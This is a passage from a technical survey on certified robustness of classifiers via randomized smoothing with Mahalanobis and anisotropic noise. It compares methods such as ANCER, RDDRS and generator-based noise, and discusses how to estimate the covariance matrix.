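Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, restate the main result. Suppose that f returns the top class on a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then no change with an L2 length below

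R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

alters the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Since the other classes share what the top class leaves over, one can always use p_B = 1 − p_A, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, it is 1.16.

The vote is stable because moving the input by δ moves every noisy copy by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the distributions of the old and new copies overlap heavily, so the share of copies that f assigns to each class cannot change much. The guarantee applies only to g, and f may still change its answer when x changes slightly.

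### Noise with covariance Σ

Let the noise have distribution N(0, Σ). Suppose f returns class a on a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, where p > ½. Let r = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) be the Mahalanobis length of a change δ. For the proof, we find the classifier that meets this condition on p but is least likely to return a on a noisy copy of x + δ.

1. **Find the worst classifier.** Among all classifiers that return a with probability p around x, the worst one returns a as rarely as possible around x + δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, it returns a exactly where noisy copies of x are most likely relative to noisy copies of x + δ. Both clouds have the same covariance, so this region is a half-space of points z with δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − x) ≤ t.
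2. **Find the threshold.** For a noisy copy of x, the quantity δᵀΣ⁻¹n is a single Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance δᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹δ = r². For the half-space to have probability p, t must be rΦ⁻¹(p).
3. **Move the input.** Around x + δ, the same quantity has mean r² and standard deviation r. It stays below t with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r).
4. **Compare with one half.** This probability is above ½ exactly when r < Φ⁻¹(p).

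Class a therefore keeps its majority for every change δ with

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

Whitening the inputs and applying the result for isotropic noise gives the same radius more quickly.

For the two features with correlation 0.8, Σ has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. If p = 0.99, the certified Mahalanobis radius is 2.326. The ellipsoid's semi-axes are 2.326 · √1.8 = 3.12 in the direction where both features rise together and 2.326 · √0.2 = 1.04 in the direction where one rises and the other falls.

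For a linear classifier with two classes, the certified radius is exact. For example, if classifiers with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give the input a score of 1, noise with covariance Σ leaves the first score positive with probability 0.701 and the second with probability 0.943. Applying Φ⁻¹ to these probabilities gives 0.527 and 1.581, which are the classifiers' true Mahalanobis radii. For a deep network, the certified radius is based on the worst case, a flat decision boundary, so the true radius of g may be larger.

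For independent noise with standard deviations σᵢ, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* gives the radius of the largest L2 ball inside the certified region as min(σᵢ) · Φ⁻¹(p). Adding noise to the other features reduces this radius only if it lowers p. For correlated noise, the square root of the covariance matrix's smallest eigenvalue replaces min(σᵢ). In the example, both features have a standard deviation of 1, so the formula for independent noise would give an L2 radius of 2.33, but the correct value is 1.04.

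Hong and colleagues extend the change of coordinates to other noise distributions and norms. They multiply isotropic noise by an invertible matrix that they call the covariance matrix, although it acts as a square root of the covariance. Putting the data covariance into their formula therefore gives an ellipsoid with semi-axes proportional to λᵢ instead of √λᵢ. The certificate is still valid, but it covers a much more elongated region than the Mahalanobis ball.

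### Noise strength and the number of samples

Noise with the full data covariance Σ varies as much as the data, which usually makes inputs very hard to classify. A user can reduce the noise to N(0, τ²Σ), with τ below 1. The certified radius, measured with the original Σ, is then τΦ⁻¹(p). Lowering τ tends to raise p, but it also shrinks the radius for any given p. Training f on inputs with the same noise helps it classify noisy inputs.

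The probability p is unknown, so the certificate relies on sampling. Following the usual procedure, Eiras and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to estimate its probability. They replace the observed share with a lower confidence bound that exceeds p with probability at most 0.001. If the bound is ½ or less, the system abstains. On a single GPU, this took 1.6 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

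The number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is only 0.99993, so the Mahalanobis radius cannot exceed 3.81τ. A radius of 5 with τ = 1 would require about 24 million copies.

This limit matters most for inputs with many features. A tenth of the typical Mahalanobis distance between two data points is 1.4 for 100 features and 7.8 for a CIFAR-10 image. Certifying a radius of 1.4 requires τ of at least 0.37, which may be workable. Certifying a radius of 7.8 requires τ of at least 2.05, or noise about twice as strong as the variation between images. With practical sample sizes, smoothing can therefore certify a Mahalanobis ball that is substantial for tabular data but small relative to the spread of an image dataset.

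### Chi quantiles in place of normal ones

Erdemir and colleagues also prove a smoothing theorem for N(0, Σ), but with a different radius. Their Theorem 4.2 covers two classes and certifies all changes with

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ q(p) − q(½),

where q is the quantile function of the chi distribution with d degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the length of a d-dimensional standard Gaussian vector.

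The proof uses the half-space δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − x) ≤ t, as above. Whether a noisy copy falls in this half-space depends on a single Gaussian variable, however many features there are, and not on the length of the whole noise vector. The quantiles should therefore be those of the standard normal distribution. Because its median is 0, the radius is Φ⁻¹(p).

With two features and p = 0.99, the chi quantile is 3.035 and the median is 1.177, so the printed theorem gives a radius of 1.857, a fifth less than the correct 2.326. With the spam detector's 31 features, the theorem's radius is 1.72, and as d grows, it approaches Φ⁻¹(p)/√2, or 1.645.

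The theorem's proof is wrong as written, but the printed radius is never too large, in any dimension. This is because the length of a vector changes by at most as much as the vector moves, and a standard inequality for Gaussian variables implies that the p-quantile of any quantity with this property exceeds its median by at most Φ⁻¹(p).

### The spam detector under smoothing

Erdemir and colleagues smoothed their Twitter spam detector with five kinds of noise. As in their linear-programming test, they compared a network trained on L2 changes with one trained on Mahalanobis changes. The table shows the share of samples certified.

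| Noise | After L2 training | After Mahalanobis training |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 50.96% | 61.8% |
| Weighted by correlation with the label | 61.11% | 67.14% |
| Weighted by Shapley values | 64.24% | 71.25% |
| Covariance of all users | 65.72% | 85.34% |
| Covariance of legitimate users | 66.45% | 90.11% |

Comparisons within a row are the most informative because the noise is the same for both networks. Mahalanobis training raises the certified share in every row, by 10.8 percentage points for isotropic noise and 23.7 points for noise with the covariance of legitimate users. In the linear-programming test, the gain for the Mahalanobis ball was only 1.1 points. The smoothing results are clearer evidence that the training helps against the changes it was designed for, though the researchers do not report how much the results in this table vary between training runs.

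Comparisons between rows are harder to interpret. Erdemir and colleagues give an average L2 size of 2.8 for the certification, which suggests that they matched the rows by size. But regions of equal average size still cover different changes to the input. Each row also describes a different classifier, because the noise is part of the smoothed classifier. If the software used chi quantiles for the non-isotropic rows and the standard formula for the isotropic one, smoothing could certify more than the non-isotropic rows show.

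The changes used in training were also very large. Their average L2 length was 5, almost as large as the root-mean-square distance of an account from the mean, which is √31, or about 5.6, because the features are standardized.

### Fitting the ellipsoid to the classifier

Eiras and colleagues derive the correct radius differently. Let g_c(x) be the average score that f gives to class c over noisy copies of x. They prove that Φ⁻¹(g_c(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in Mahalanobis distance, so moving x by a distance r changes this value by at most r.

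The proof bounds the slope of Φ⁻¹(g_c) in any whitened direction u. This slope is

E[f_c(x + n) · uᵀΣ^(−1/2)n] / φ(Φ⁻¹(g_c(x))),

where φ is the standard normal density. For a given value of g_c, the numerator is largest if f_c is 1 on a half-space and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the denominator, so the slope is at most 1. To change the vote, an attacker has to close the gap between the top class and another class. Both can move by at most r, so the certified radius is half the gap between their values of Φ⁻¹. The argument also covers networks that output a score between 0 and 1 for each class instead of a single answer.

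For Gaussian noise, the change of coordinates used by Hong and colleagues gives the same formula as such Lipschitz bounds, and therefore the same certificate, although they describe their method as tighter.

The theorem holds for any positive definite Σ, which lets ANCER choose a different diagonal Σ for each input. The search starts from the best isotropic noise for that input and takes 100 gradient steps to increase the ellipsoid's proxy radius, which is the radius of an L2 ball with the same volume. It estimates the effect of each step from 100 noisy copies of the input. An extra term favors a longer shortest semi-axis, and every feature must receive at least as much noise as in the isotropic solution.

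The results below are for CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian noise as Cohen and colleagues recommend. The means include misclassified images, each with a radius of zero.

| | Fixed isotropic noise | Isotropic noise chosen per image | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 77% |
| Certified accuracy at L2 radius 1 | 27% | 39% | 53% |
| Mean L2 radius | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 |
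| Mean proxy radius | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.772 |

The gain depends on how the network was trained. For networks trained by MACER, a method that directly enlarges isotropic radii, the three mean L2 radii are 0.970, 1.007 and 1.136. Certified accuracy at radius 1 for these networks is 34% with ANCER and 37% with fixed noise. On ImageNet, with networks trained as Cohen and colleagues recommend, the mean L2 radius rises from 1.098 with fixed noise to 1.810 with ANCER.

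ANCER makes Σ large in directions where noise does not disturb the classifier, whether or not the data vary in those directions, so its ellipsoids are not Mahalanobis balls of the data. If a network ignores a pixel that is black in every training image, ANCER can stretch the region far along that pixel, while a data-based ellipsoid would have zero width there. ANCER's ellipsoids also seem fairly round, because the mean proxy radius is only 22% larger than the mean L2 radius.

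A large ANCER region therefore shows where a classifier happens to be insensitive. It does not directly answer whether the classifier withstands changes that resemble variation in the data. If the noise has covariance S and the certified radius is r, the largest data-shaped ball inside the region has Mahalanobis radius

r / √(largest eigenvalue of S⁻¹Σ),

where Σ is now the data covariance. With isotropic noise S = I, r = 2.326 and the two correlated features, this is 1.73. One direction with little noise and much variation in the data is enough to make it very small.

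### Ellipsoids that can tilt

A diagonal Σ keeps the ellipsoid's axes parallel to the feature axes, so rotating the data can worsen ANCER's certificate even though the problem is the same. *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification* (Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon, 2022) removes this restriction by optimizing a full matrix for each input. Its method, RDDRS, treats the set of positive definite matrices as a curved space and moves along its shortest paths, so that every step ends at another positive definite matrix.

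The comparison of RDDRS with ANCER used MNIST networks trained with noise levels of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5. RDDRS certified more images at almost every proxy radius, and its lead was greatest at radii above 3. ANCER was slightly better at small radii for the lowest noise level. The proxy radius measures volume, so these results don't show that RDDRS certifies larger L2 balls.

Labarbarie and colleagues print the anisotropic radius as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), omitting the factor ½. With p_B = 1 − p_A, this is twice the correct radius. They write that they follow earlier work in estimating only p_A, so their software may well compute the correct value. If it used the printed formula for RDDRS alone, correcting the error could remove much of RDDRS's reported lead.

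Searching for a full matrix for each input takes more computation than searching for a diagonal one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a full symmetric matrix has 307,720 free entries instead of the 784 in a diagonal matrix. Labarbarie and colleagues use 20,000 noisy copies for each gradient estimate, compared with 100 for ANCER. They consider CIFAR-10 feasible but expect ImageNet to be very challenging. A matrix computed once from the data can also tilt the ball relative to the pixel axes, and it requires no search for each input.

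### Why choosing the noise per input can break the guarantee

The smoothing theorem compares votes at x and x + δ under the same noise distribution. If the system chooses the noise covariance Σ based on the input, it uses Σ(x) for the clean input and Σ(x + δ) for the altered one. The certificate applies only to the classifier smoothed with Σ(x), so the vote can change at x + δ even inside the certified region.

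Súkeník and colleagues show how little the noise can vary before this becomes serious. They study isotropic noise with a standard deviation of σ₀ at the clean input and σ₁ at the altered one. When these differ, the worst classifier separates the classes by a sphere instead of a flat boundary. Let N be the number of features and t = σ₁²/σ₀² < 1. If

log t + 1 − t < 2 log(1 − p) / N,

knowing p is not enough to certify any altered input, however close it is to the original.

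For p = 0.999, this rules out every σ₁ below 0.908σ₀ on MNIST, 0.953σ₀ on CIFAR-10 and 0.994σ₀ on ImageNet. For a table with 31 features, the limit would be about 0.57σ₀, which leaves a much wider range of possible σ₁. These are minimum requirements, and certifying an altered input at a useful distance requires the two noise levels to be even closer.

The limits come from how noise behaves in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 almost always has a length close to 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. Reducing σ by 5% shortens the typical length by 1.4, which is four standard deviations. The two noise distributions then hardly overlap even if they have the same centre, and a base classifier could give them different classes.

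Súkeník and colleagues obtain valid certificates with input-dependent noise by restricting how quickly σ(x) can change. Their certified radius is the distance to the nearest altered input that they cannot certify. The restriction removes most of the benefit of varying the noise. In a comparison by Hong and colleagues, this method certifies 18% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 1, while ordinary smoothing certifies 22%.

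Computing the data covariance in advance avoids the problem, because clean and altered inputs then get the same noise. The problem returns when the covariance depends on an input's neighbours, as in Niazi and colleagues' randomized manifold smoothing.

### Remembering certified regions

ANCER deals with the problem by storing in memory every input it has certified, along with the input's class and certified region. Eiras and colleagues adapted this approach from Alfarra and colleagues (2020). When a new input arrives, ANCER certifies it and compares the result with all stored entries of a different class.

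- If the new input lies inside a stored region, the system abstains.
- If only the regions overlap, the system replaces the new region with a smaller L2 ball that avoids the stored one.

No two stored regions with different classes can then overlap. This guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary smoothing, because an attacker who alters a stored input within its region cannot obtain a different class but may be able to make the system abstain. The protection also begins only after the clean input has been stored. If the altered version arrives first, the system has nothing to compare it with and may store a region with the wrong class, which can later make it reject the clean input. The certified accuracy of a test set therefore does not apply to altered versions of inputs that the system has never seen.

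With the memory, each prediction requires a full certification, and the number of comparisons grows with the number of stored inputs. The answers can also depend on the order in which inputs arrive. Eiras and colleagues found few overlapping regions in their tests and never found an input inside a region of another class, so the order made almost no difference there. But those tests used separate images, and an attacker would deliberately send inputs close to stored ones. Certification took 2.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.6 seconds for fixed noise. Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline use.

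### Noise from a trained generator

Two related methods use a small neural network, the generator, to choose the noise for each image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* introduced the idea in 2022, and Hong and colleagues developed it further in 2025. The generator outputs a standard deviation and a mean for each pixel, so the noise can also shift the image. A fixed mean does not affect the smoothing theorem, because it shifts the noise distributions around x and x + δ equally.

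The reported L2 results on CIFAR-10 are much higher than those of other methods. The networks differ between papers, so small differences in results mean little. The last column shows what the guarantee covers when the system receives an altered image.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed isotropic noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 43% | 22% | 7% | Every altered image in the ball |
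| Slowly varying noise (Súkeník and colleagues) | 43% | 18% | 0% | Every altered image in the ball |
| ANCER | 77% | 53% | 17% | Altered versions of stored images, which may lead to abstention |
| Generator, 2022 | 68% | 55% | 36% | Only a system that keeps the clean image's noise |
| Generator, 2025 | 81% | 77% | 68% | Only a system that keeps the clean image's noise |

On ImageNet, the 2025 method certifies 50% of images at radius 2, compared with 44% for ANCER. At radius 1, it certifies 58%, compared with 62% for ANCER. The generator increases computing time per ImageNet image only from 27.1 to 27.4 seconds.

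Hong and colleagues argue that their method needs no memory, because the generator takes only the clean image as input and the noise stays the same for every altered version. Their theorem is correct for a classifier whose noise is fixed in this way. But a system under attack receives x + δ and has no access to x. The paper's prediction algorithm runs the generator on whatever input arrives, so its noise can differ from the noise used in the certificate.

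Such a certificate can be very misleading. In an extreme case, the generator contains an ordinary, fragile classifier and uses the mean to encode that classifier's answer as a mark on each image, such as a strong pattern in one corner. If the base network relies only on this mark, it gives nearly all noisy copies the same class, and the certified radius reaches its maximum. But a tiny change to the image can change the fragile classifier's answer, which changes the mark and therefore the vote.

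There is no evidence that the trained generators do exactly this, but training pushes them in this direction because it favours any shift that makes the noisy image easier to classify. Hong and colleagues observe that their generator produces large shifts to compensate for strong noise. The 2022 paper describes the shift as moving an image towards the centre of its class, which requires the generator to have some information about the class.

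The 2022 paper reports an experiment that attacks images before certification. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 fell from 49% to 30%, and from 33% to 19% with fixed noise. This does not test the certificate, because the attack could change every pixel by 16/255, an L2 distance of up to 24, while the largest radius reported is 3.5. A proper test would keep the attack inside the certified region and run the generator again on the altered image.

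The single noise pattern that Hong and colleagues learned for a whole dataset does not depend on the input, so its certificates are sound without a memory of earlier inputs. Its gains in L2 radius were modest. The very large gains came from the version that adapts the noise to each input, whose guarantee does not cover the classifier as deployed.

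## Which covariance should be used, and how is it estimated?

Verifiers and randomized smoothing can certify an ellipsoid of any shape, so the choice of covariance matrix Σ determines what a Mahalanobis certificate covers. Researchers have computed Σ from a whole dataset, from one class, and from the training inputs nearest to a single input. An estimate from a smaller group can match the data around an input more closely, but it uses fewer samples.

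### The whole dataset, one class or the nearest neighbours

A covariance estimated from a whole dataset uses every sample, and the tabular datasets that Erdemir and colleagues tested have plenty: 1,000 bank customers with 12 usable features, about 33,000 Twitter accounts with 31, and 600,000 Windows programs with 2,381. A single matrix can still describe the data poorly if they follow a curve. For example, if the data lie evenly on a circle of radius 10, both coordinates have variance 50 and are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis ball is then round, although near any given point the data vary only along the circle.

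A class covariance describes how inputs with the same label vary. For an unlabelled input, the system needs a rule for choosing which class's covariance to use. If it uses the predicted class, an attacker who changes the prediction also changes the covariance. Erdemir and colleagues avoid this by using the covariance of the harmless class for every input.

Another solution is to pool the classes. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026), a paper on classifying images and detecting unfamiliar ones, subtracts the class mean from each sample and computes one covariance matrix from the results. This uses all the samples and prevents the distance between classes from lengthening the ellipsoid.

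A local covariance can follow the circle. Niazi and colleagues estimate theirs from neighbours chosen by Euclidean distance, so the resulting ellipsoid depends on the units of the features, unlike one based on the covariance of the whole dataset.

### Pixels or learned features

Σ can also be the covariance of the features that a network computes from an image. There are usually far fewer features than pixels, so the same number of images gives a better estimate. Niazi and colleagues add that their method needs a space in which Euclidean distance between nearby points is meaningful. They consider this assumption more natural for some learned features and for aligned portraits than for raw photographs, where an object's position affects the pixel values.

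However, a certificate for learned features covers changes to those features, while an attacker usually changes pixels. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the map from pixels to features, a radius r in feature space implies an L2 radius of r/L in pixel space. For a large network, a provable L may be so large that r/L is negligible.

### Why the inverse is fragile

A covariance matrix computed from n samples has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. With fewer samples than features it is singular, so Σ⁻¹ does not exist. It is also singular, however many samples there are, if one feature is a linear combination of others, as in a table with columns for income, loan size and "income minus loan size".

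Even when the sample covariance has an inverse, that inverse can be inaccurate. *Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator for Large Dimensional Precision Matrix* (2013) notes that it is a biased estimate of the true inverse, and that the error persists as the sample grows if the number of features grows in proportion. For 100 Gaussian features and 200 samples, the average squared Mahalanobis length of a fixed change is about twice its true value. With 1,000 samples, it is 11% too large.

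The errors are worst at the extremes. The largest sample eigenvalues tend to be too large and the smallest too small (Ledoit and Wolf, 2012, *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*). Suppose all 100 features are uncorrelated with variance 1, so the true Mahalanobis ball is round. With 200 samples, the estimated eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so the estimated ball has semi-axes between 0.29ε and 1.71ε purely by chance. Errors in the small eigenvalues matter most because computing the squared Mahalanobis length involves dividing by the eigenvalues.

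These errors do not invalidate a certificate. Verifiers and smoothing use Σ or its square root, not its inverse, and their proofs hold for whatever ellipsoid the estimate describes. But that ellipsoid may not have the intended shape. In the example, a certificate with estimated radius 1 guarantees a true Mahalanobis radius of only 0.29.

The error can be much smaller for a particular classifier. If the weights w of a linear classifier do not depend on the samples used to estimate Σ, the estimate of wᵀΣw has a standard error of about 10% with 200 samples, which changes the radius by about 5%. The error is larger if the same samples determine both w and Σ, because training can favour directions whose variance is small in those samples by chance. For example, linear discriminant analysis computes w by multiplying the inverse covariance by the difference between class means, and its estimated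 Mahalanobis radius would be too large by a factor of about 2 in this example. Estimating Σ from samples that were not used to train the classifier removes this bias.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect of sample size on a related task, using Mahalanobis distance to detect requests that a chatbot had not learned to handle. They trained a language model that represents each sentence by 768 features on five sentences per class, then varied only the number of sentences used to estimate the covariance. The probability that an unfamiliar request gets a larger distance than a familiar one rose from 85.0% with 60 sentences to 98.9% with about 30,000.

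Talur and colleagues attribute the poor result to the singular covariance matrix. When Σ has no inverse, they use a pseudoinverse, which ignores directions in which the samples don't vary. An unfamiliar sentence can therefore differ greatly in one of those directions without increasing its distance. But most of the improvement came with the first 400 sentences, when the matrix was still singular, so the samples may only need to cover the directions that matter for the task.

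### Shrinkage, floors and truncation

Several standard corrections make Σ invertible or limit the influence of small eigenvalues. Each also changes the perturbation model.

**Shrinkage** mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

(1 − α)Σ + α · (trace of Σ / d) · I,

where d is the number of features and α lies between 0 and 1. This moves every eigenvalue towards the average eigenvalue but keeps the principal directions, so it cannot correct a wrong tilt. *COMBOOD* (2026), which also detects unfamiliar images, instead adds a constant to every diagonal entry of Σ. If the constant is large, Mahalanobis distance becomes nearly proportional to Euclidean distance.

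**An eigenvalue floor** replaces every eigenvalue below a chosen value by that value.

**Truncation** keeps only the leading principal directions. This shrinks the set of allowed perturbations if changes in the discarded directions are forbidden, but enlarges it if those changes are not counted in the distance.

Suppose the estimated eigenvalues are 9, 1, 0.04 and 0. The table shows how far an attacker can move along each principal direction at ε = 1.

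| Perturbation model | Variance 9 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.04 | Variance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Shrinkage with α = 0.1 | 2.89 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Floor of 0.01 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Two directions kept, other changes forbidden | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two directions kept, other changes ignored | 3 | 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Putting a floor on the eigenvalues of the covariance can only enlarge the ellipsoid, so a certificate for the new ellipsoid also covers the original. Shrinkage lengthens the short axes but shortens the longest, so neither ellipsoid contains the other, and a certificate for one may not cover the other.

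Niazi and colleagues truncate by forbidding changes in the discarded directions, which gives the weakest certificate in the table. Ignoring those changes when measuring distance gives the strongest, because the prediction must then stay the same however large they are. An ordinary network is unlikely to meet this condition, but the classifier of Pfrommer and colleagues meets it by design because it removes the discarded directions from every input.

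The corrections can change the set considerably. According to Pfrommer and colleagues, 620 principal components hold 99% of the variance of CIFAR-10, which leaves 1% for the other 2,452. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 would roughly triple the typical semi-axis in those low-variance directions.

Shrinkage towards the identity also makes the result depend on units again. In the loan table, shrinkage with α = 0.1 would raise the standard deviation used for loan size from about 8,400 to 16,000 dollars, only because income has a much larger variance. Standardizing the features first avoids this, and is also advisable before applying floors or truncation.

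Talur and colleagues tested both shrinkage with α = 0.1 and a matrix that keeps the variances but sets all covariances to zero. The rows below come from different sets of requests, so only comparisons within a row are informative.

| Sentences used for Σ | Uncorrected | Shrinkage | Variances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
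| 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| 1,500 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 95.7 |

Shrinkage helps greatly with few samples but makes no difference with 1,500 samples, about twice the number of features. With up to 60 sentences, keeping only the variances works almost as well as shrinkage, which suggests that so few samples provide little information about correlations. These results are for detection, and nobody has shown that the best α for detection is also best for a perturbation model.

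α can also come from the data. A formula by Ledoit and Wolf picks the value that minimizes the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, and it performed about as well as α = 0.1 in these tests. Squared error depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, however, while the short axes of the ellipsoid depend on the small ones. Ledoit and Wolf also warn that linear shrinkage hardly helps when samples are plentiful or the true eigenvalues are widely dispersed. Their later method corrects each eigenvalue separately. They report that estimating the inverse directly gives markedly better results than inverting a corrected covariance matrix.

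To truncate the covariance, Bolluyt and Comaniciu first find the directions that hold 95% of the variance. They keep only these directions if the smallest eigenvalue among them is more than 1% of the largest. Otherwise, they keep enough directions to hold 99%. In tests with three pretrained image models, the truncated distance detected unfamiliar images better than both Euclidean distance and the full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 average results. Bolluyt and Comaniciu argue that directions with almost no variance mainly add noise. This may not hold for every network, since Kamoi and Kobayashi found that low-variance directions contributed most to detection in theirs.

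### Randomized Manifold Smoothing

Randomized Manifold Smoothing, the method of Niazi and colleagues, treats an image x as follows.

1. Find the 500 training images nearest to x in Euclidean distance.
2. Compute their covariance matrix and its principal directions. The main experiments keep 500 directions and raise any eigenvalue below 10⁻⁶ to that value.
3. Add Gaussian noise with variance σ²λᵢ along each direction, where λᵢ is the local variance. In whitened coordinates, this noise is equally strong in all the kept directions.
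4. Apply the usual smoothing test, with 30 noisy copies to guess the class and 100 new ones to find the lower bound p on its probability.
5. If p exceeds ½, certify an ellipsoid with semi-axes r√λᵢ, where r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The main test used 100 portraits from CelebA and a network that detects smiles. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 92% with local noise and 45% with isotropic noise. Under isotropic noise this strong, the classifier predicted "no smile" for almost any image, so it was right only for the unsmiling faces, and the 45% does not indicate partial robustness. At σ = 0.02, where the noise was too weak to cause this, certified accuracy was 93% with isotropic noise and 92% with local noise.

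Niazi and colleagues did not retrain the network on noisy images, although smoothing usually relies on such training. Skipping this step probably hurt isotropic smoothing more, because its noise resembles the training data less.

The certified radii are also small relative to the variation between neighbours. With 100 noisy copies, r cannot exceed 1.5σ, or 0.75 at σ = 0.5, and the average was 0.68. The typical Mahalanobis distance between two of the 500 neighbours is about 32, so the average certified radius is about 2% of that. The noise has a typical length of 11, so the noisy portraits, some of which show altered smiles or mouths, lie far outside the certified ellipsoid.

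Certifying a portrait took about 26 seconds in one configuration, including 8 seconds to find the principal directions. In some runs, the search for neighbours alone took more than 200 seconds.

### Comparing noise of equal size

Noise with the same σ can differ in strength. At σ = 0.5, the isotropic noise had a root-mean-square L2 length of 194, compared with 30 for the local noise. Niazi and colleagues therefore added two comparisons with noise of the same root-mean-square length as the local noise. One spreads the noise equally over all pixels, and the other equally over the kept directions only. The table shows certified accuracy on CelebA.

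| σ | Isotropic, same σ | All pixels, same length | Kept directions, same length | Local covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 2 | 45% | 45% | 69% | 72% |

At σ = 0.5, the gap between isotropic and local noise is 46 percentage points in this run. Matching the length of the noise closes 35 of those points, and restricting the noise to the kept directions closes another 9. The last 2 come from scaling the noise in each direction in proportion to the local standard deviation, which is the part specific to Mahalanobis distance. This part contributes 4 points at σ = 1. With 100 test images, these gains amount to two and four images, so they are weak evidence that the exact weighting matters. There is much stronger evidence that restricting the noise to directions in which similar images vary helps.

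The certified sets differ even when the noise is matched. The noise lengths imply that each portrait has about 150,000 pixel values. At σ = 0.5, equal noise over all pixels can certify an L2 ball with a radius of up to 0.12. The local ellipsoid can have semi-axes averaging about 2 in 500 directions, but it has no width in the others. Neither set contains the other, so the higher certified accuracy does not mean that one classifier is more robust overall.

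The method's results for learned features need the same caution. For an ImageNet classifier that uses sparse, interpretable features, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 63.8% with local noise and 0% with isotropic noise. This comparison uses equal σ, but the two types of noise can differ greatly in size at the same σ. In one example at σ = 1, isotropic noise moved the features by a distance of 90 and local noise by 5.

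### When the local estimate is accurate

Niazi and colleagues prove that the estimated ellipsoid approaches an ideal one under several assumptions:

- The data lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, with m dimensions.
- The neighbours are close enough to x for the surface to be nearly flat between them. The theorem measures this with the reach τ, which is large for a gently curved surface.
- The neighbours have no extreme outliers in directions along the surface (formally, they are sub-Gaussian).
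- The error in the covariance is at most a quarter of the smallest nonzero ideal eigenvalue.

For k neighbours among n training inputs, and a permitted failure probability q, the relative error is roughly of order

√((m + log(1/q))/k) + (1/τ)(k/n)^(1/m).

As k grows, the first term falls because more samples give a better estimate, while the second rises because more distant neighbours bring in the curvature of the surface. In the experiments, neighbourhoods of 250 to 750 images generally worked better under strong noise than those of 128 or 1,000.

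The theorem does not show that the ellipsoids in the main experiments are accurate. It applies to ellipsoids that keep as many directions as the surface has dimensions, while the experiments keep 500 directions from 500 neighbours. If the surface has 500 dimensions, the first term is about 1, so the error may be as large as the quantity being estimated. If it has fewer, some of the kept directions do not lie along the surface. The second term can also fall very slowly as n grows. For a surface with 20 dimensions and k = 500, increasing n from 160,000 to 1.6 million reduces (k/n)^(1/m) only from 0.75 to 0.67.

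Within a small Euclidean ball on a smooth surface, the data are spread almost evenly, so their variance, and hence the ideal ellipsoid's width, is nearly the same in every direction along the surface. The covariance therefore mostly identifies those directions and adds little information about their relative importance. This may be why weighting the noise by local variance improved the CelebA results so little.

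### Changes outside the subspace and at a new input

The certificate covers only changes within the subspace of the kept directions, which excludes nearly every possible change to a CelebA portrait. This subspace has 500 of the 150,000 dimensions, so projecting a random change onto it keeps only about 6% of the change's length.

Even the neighbours usually lie outside the certified set, whatever its radius. The subspace contains the differences between neighbours, but x also differs from each neighbour by its offset from their mean, which generally points out of the subspace. Almost any new photograph of the same face lies outside the set for the same reason. The certificate therefore covers idealized versions of natural changes, and extending it to real photographs would require some width in every direction. Setting a minimum variance for all pixel directions would provide this width, but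 would also add noise to all of them.

The guarantee also holds only if the covariance stays fixed at its value for the original input, whereas a deployed system would estimate a new one from the neighbours of the altered image. If a small alteration replaces some of the 500 neighbours, the covariance can change abruptly. The convergence theorem does not solve this problem, because it compares the estimated and ideal ellipsoids at a single input. A pooled within-class covariance avoids the problem because it is computed once, before deployment, but it cannot follow a curved surface.

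## How does data covariance shape vulnerability to small Euclidean perturbations?

A change of L2 length ε can have a Mahalanobis length of up to ε/√λmin, where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance Σ. If λmin is small, a small Euclidean change can therefore be very large relative to the spread of the data, and a Mahalanobis certificate may not cover it.

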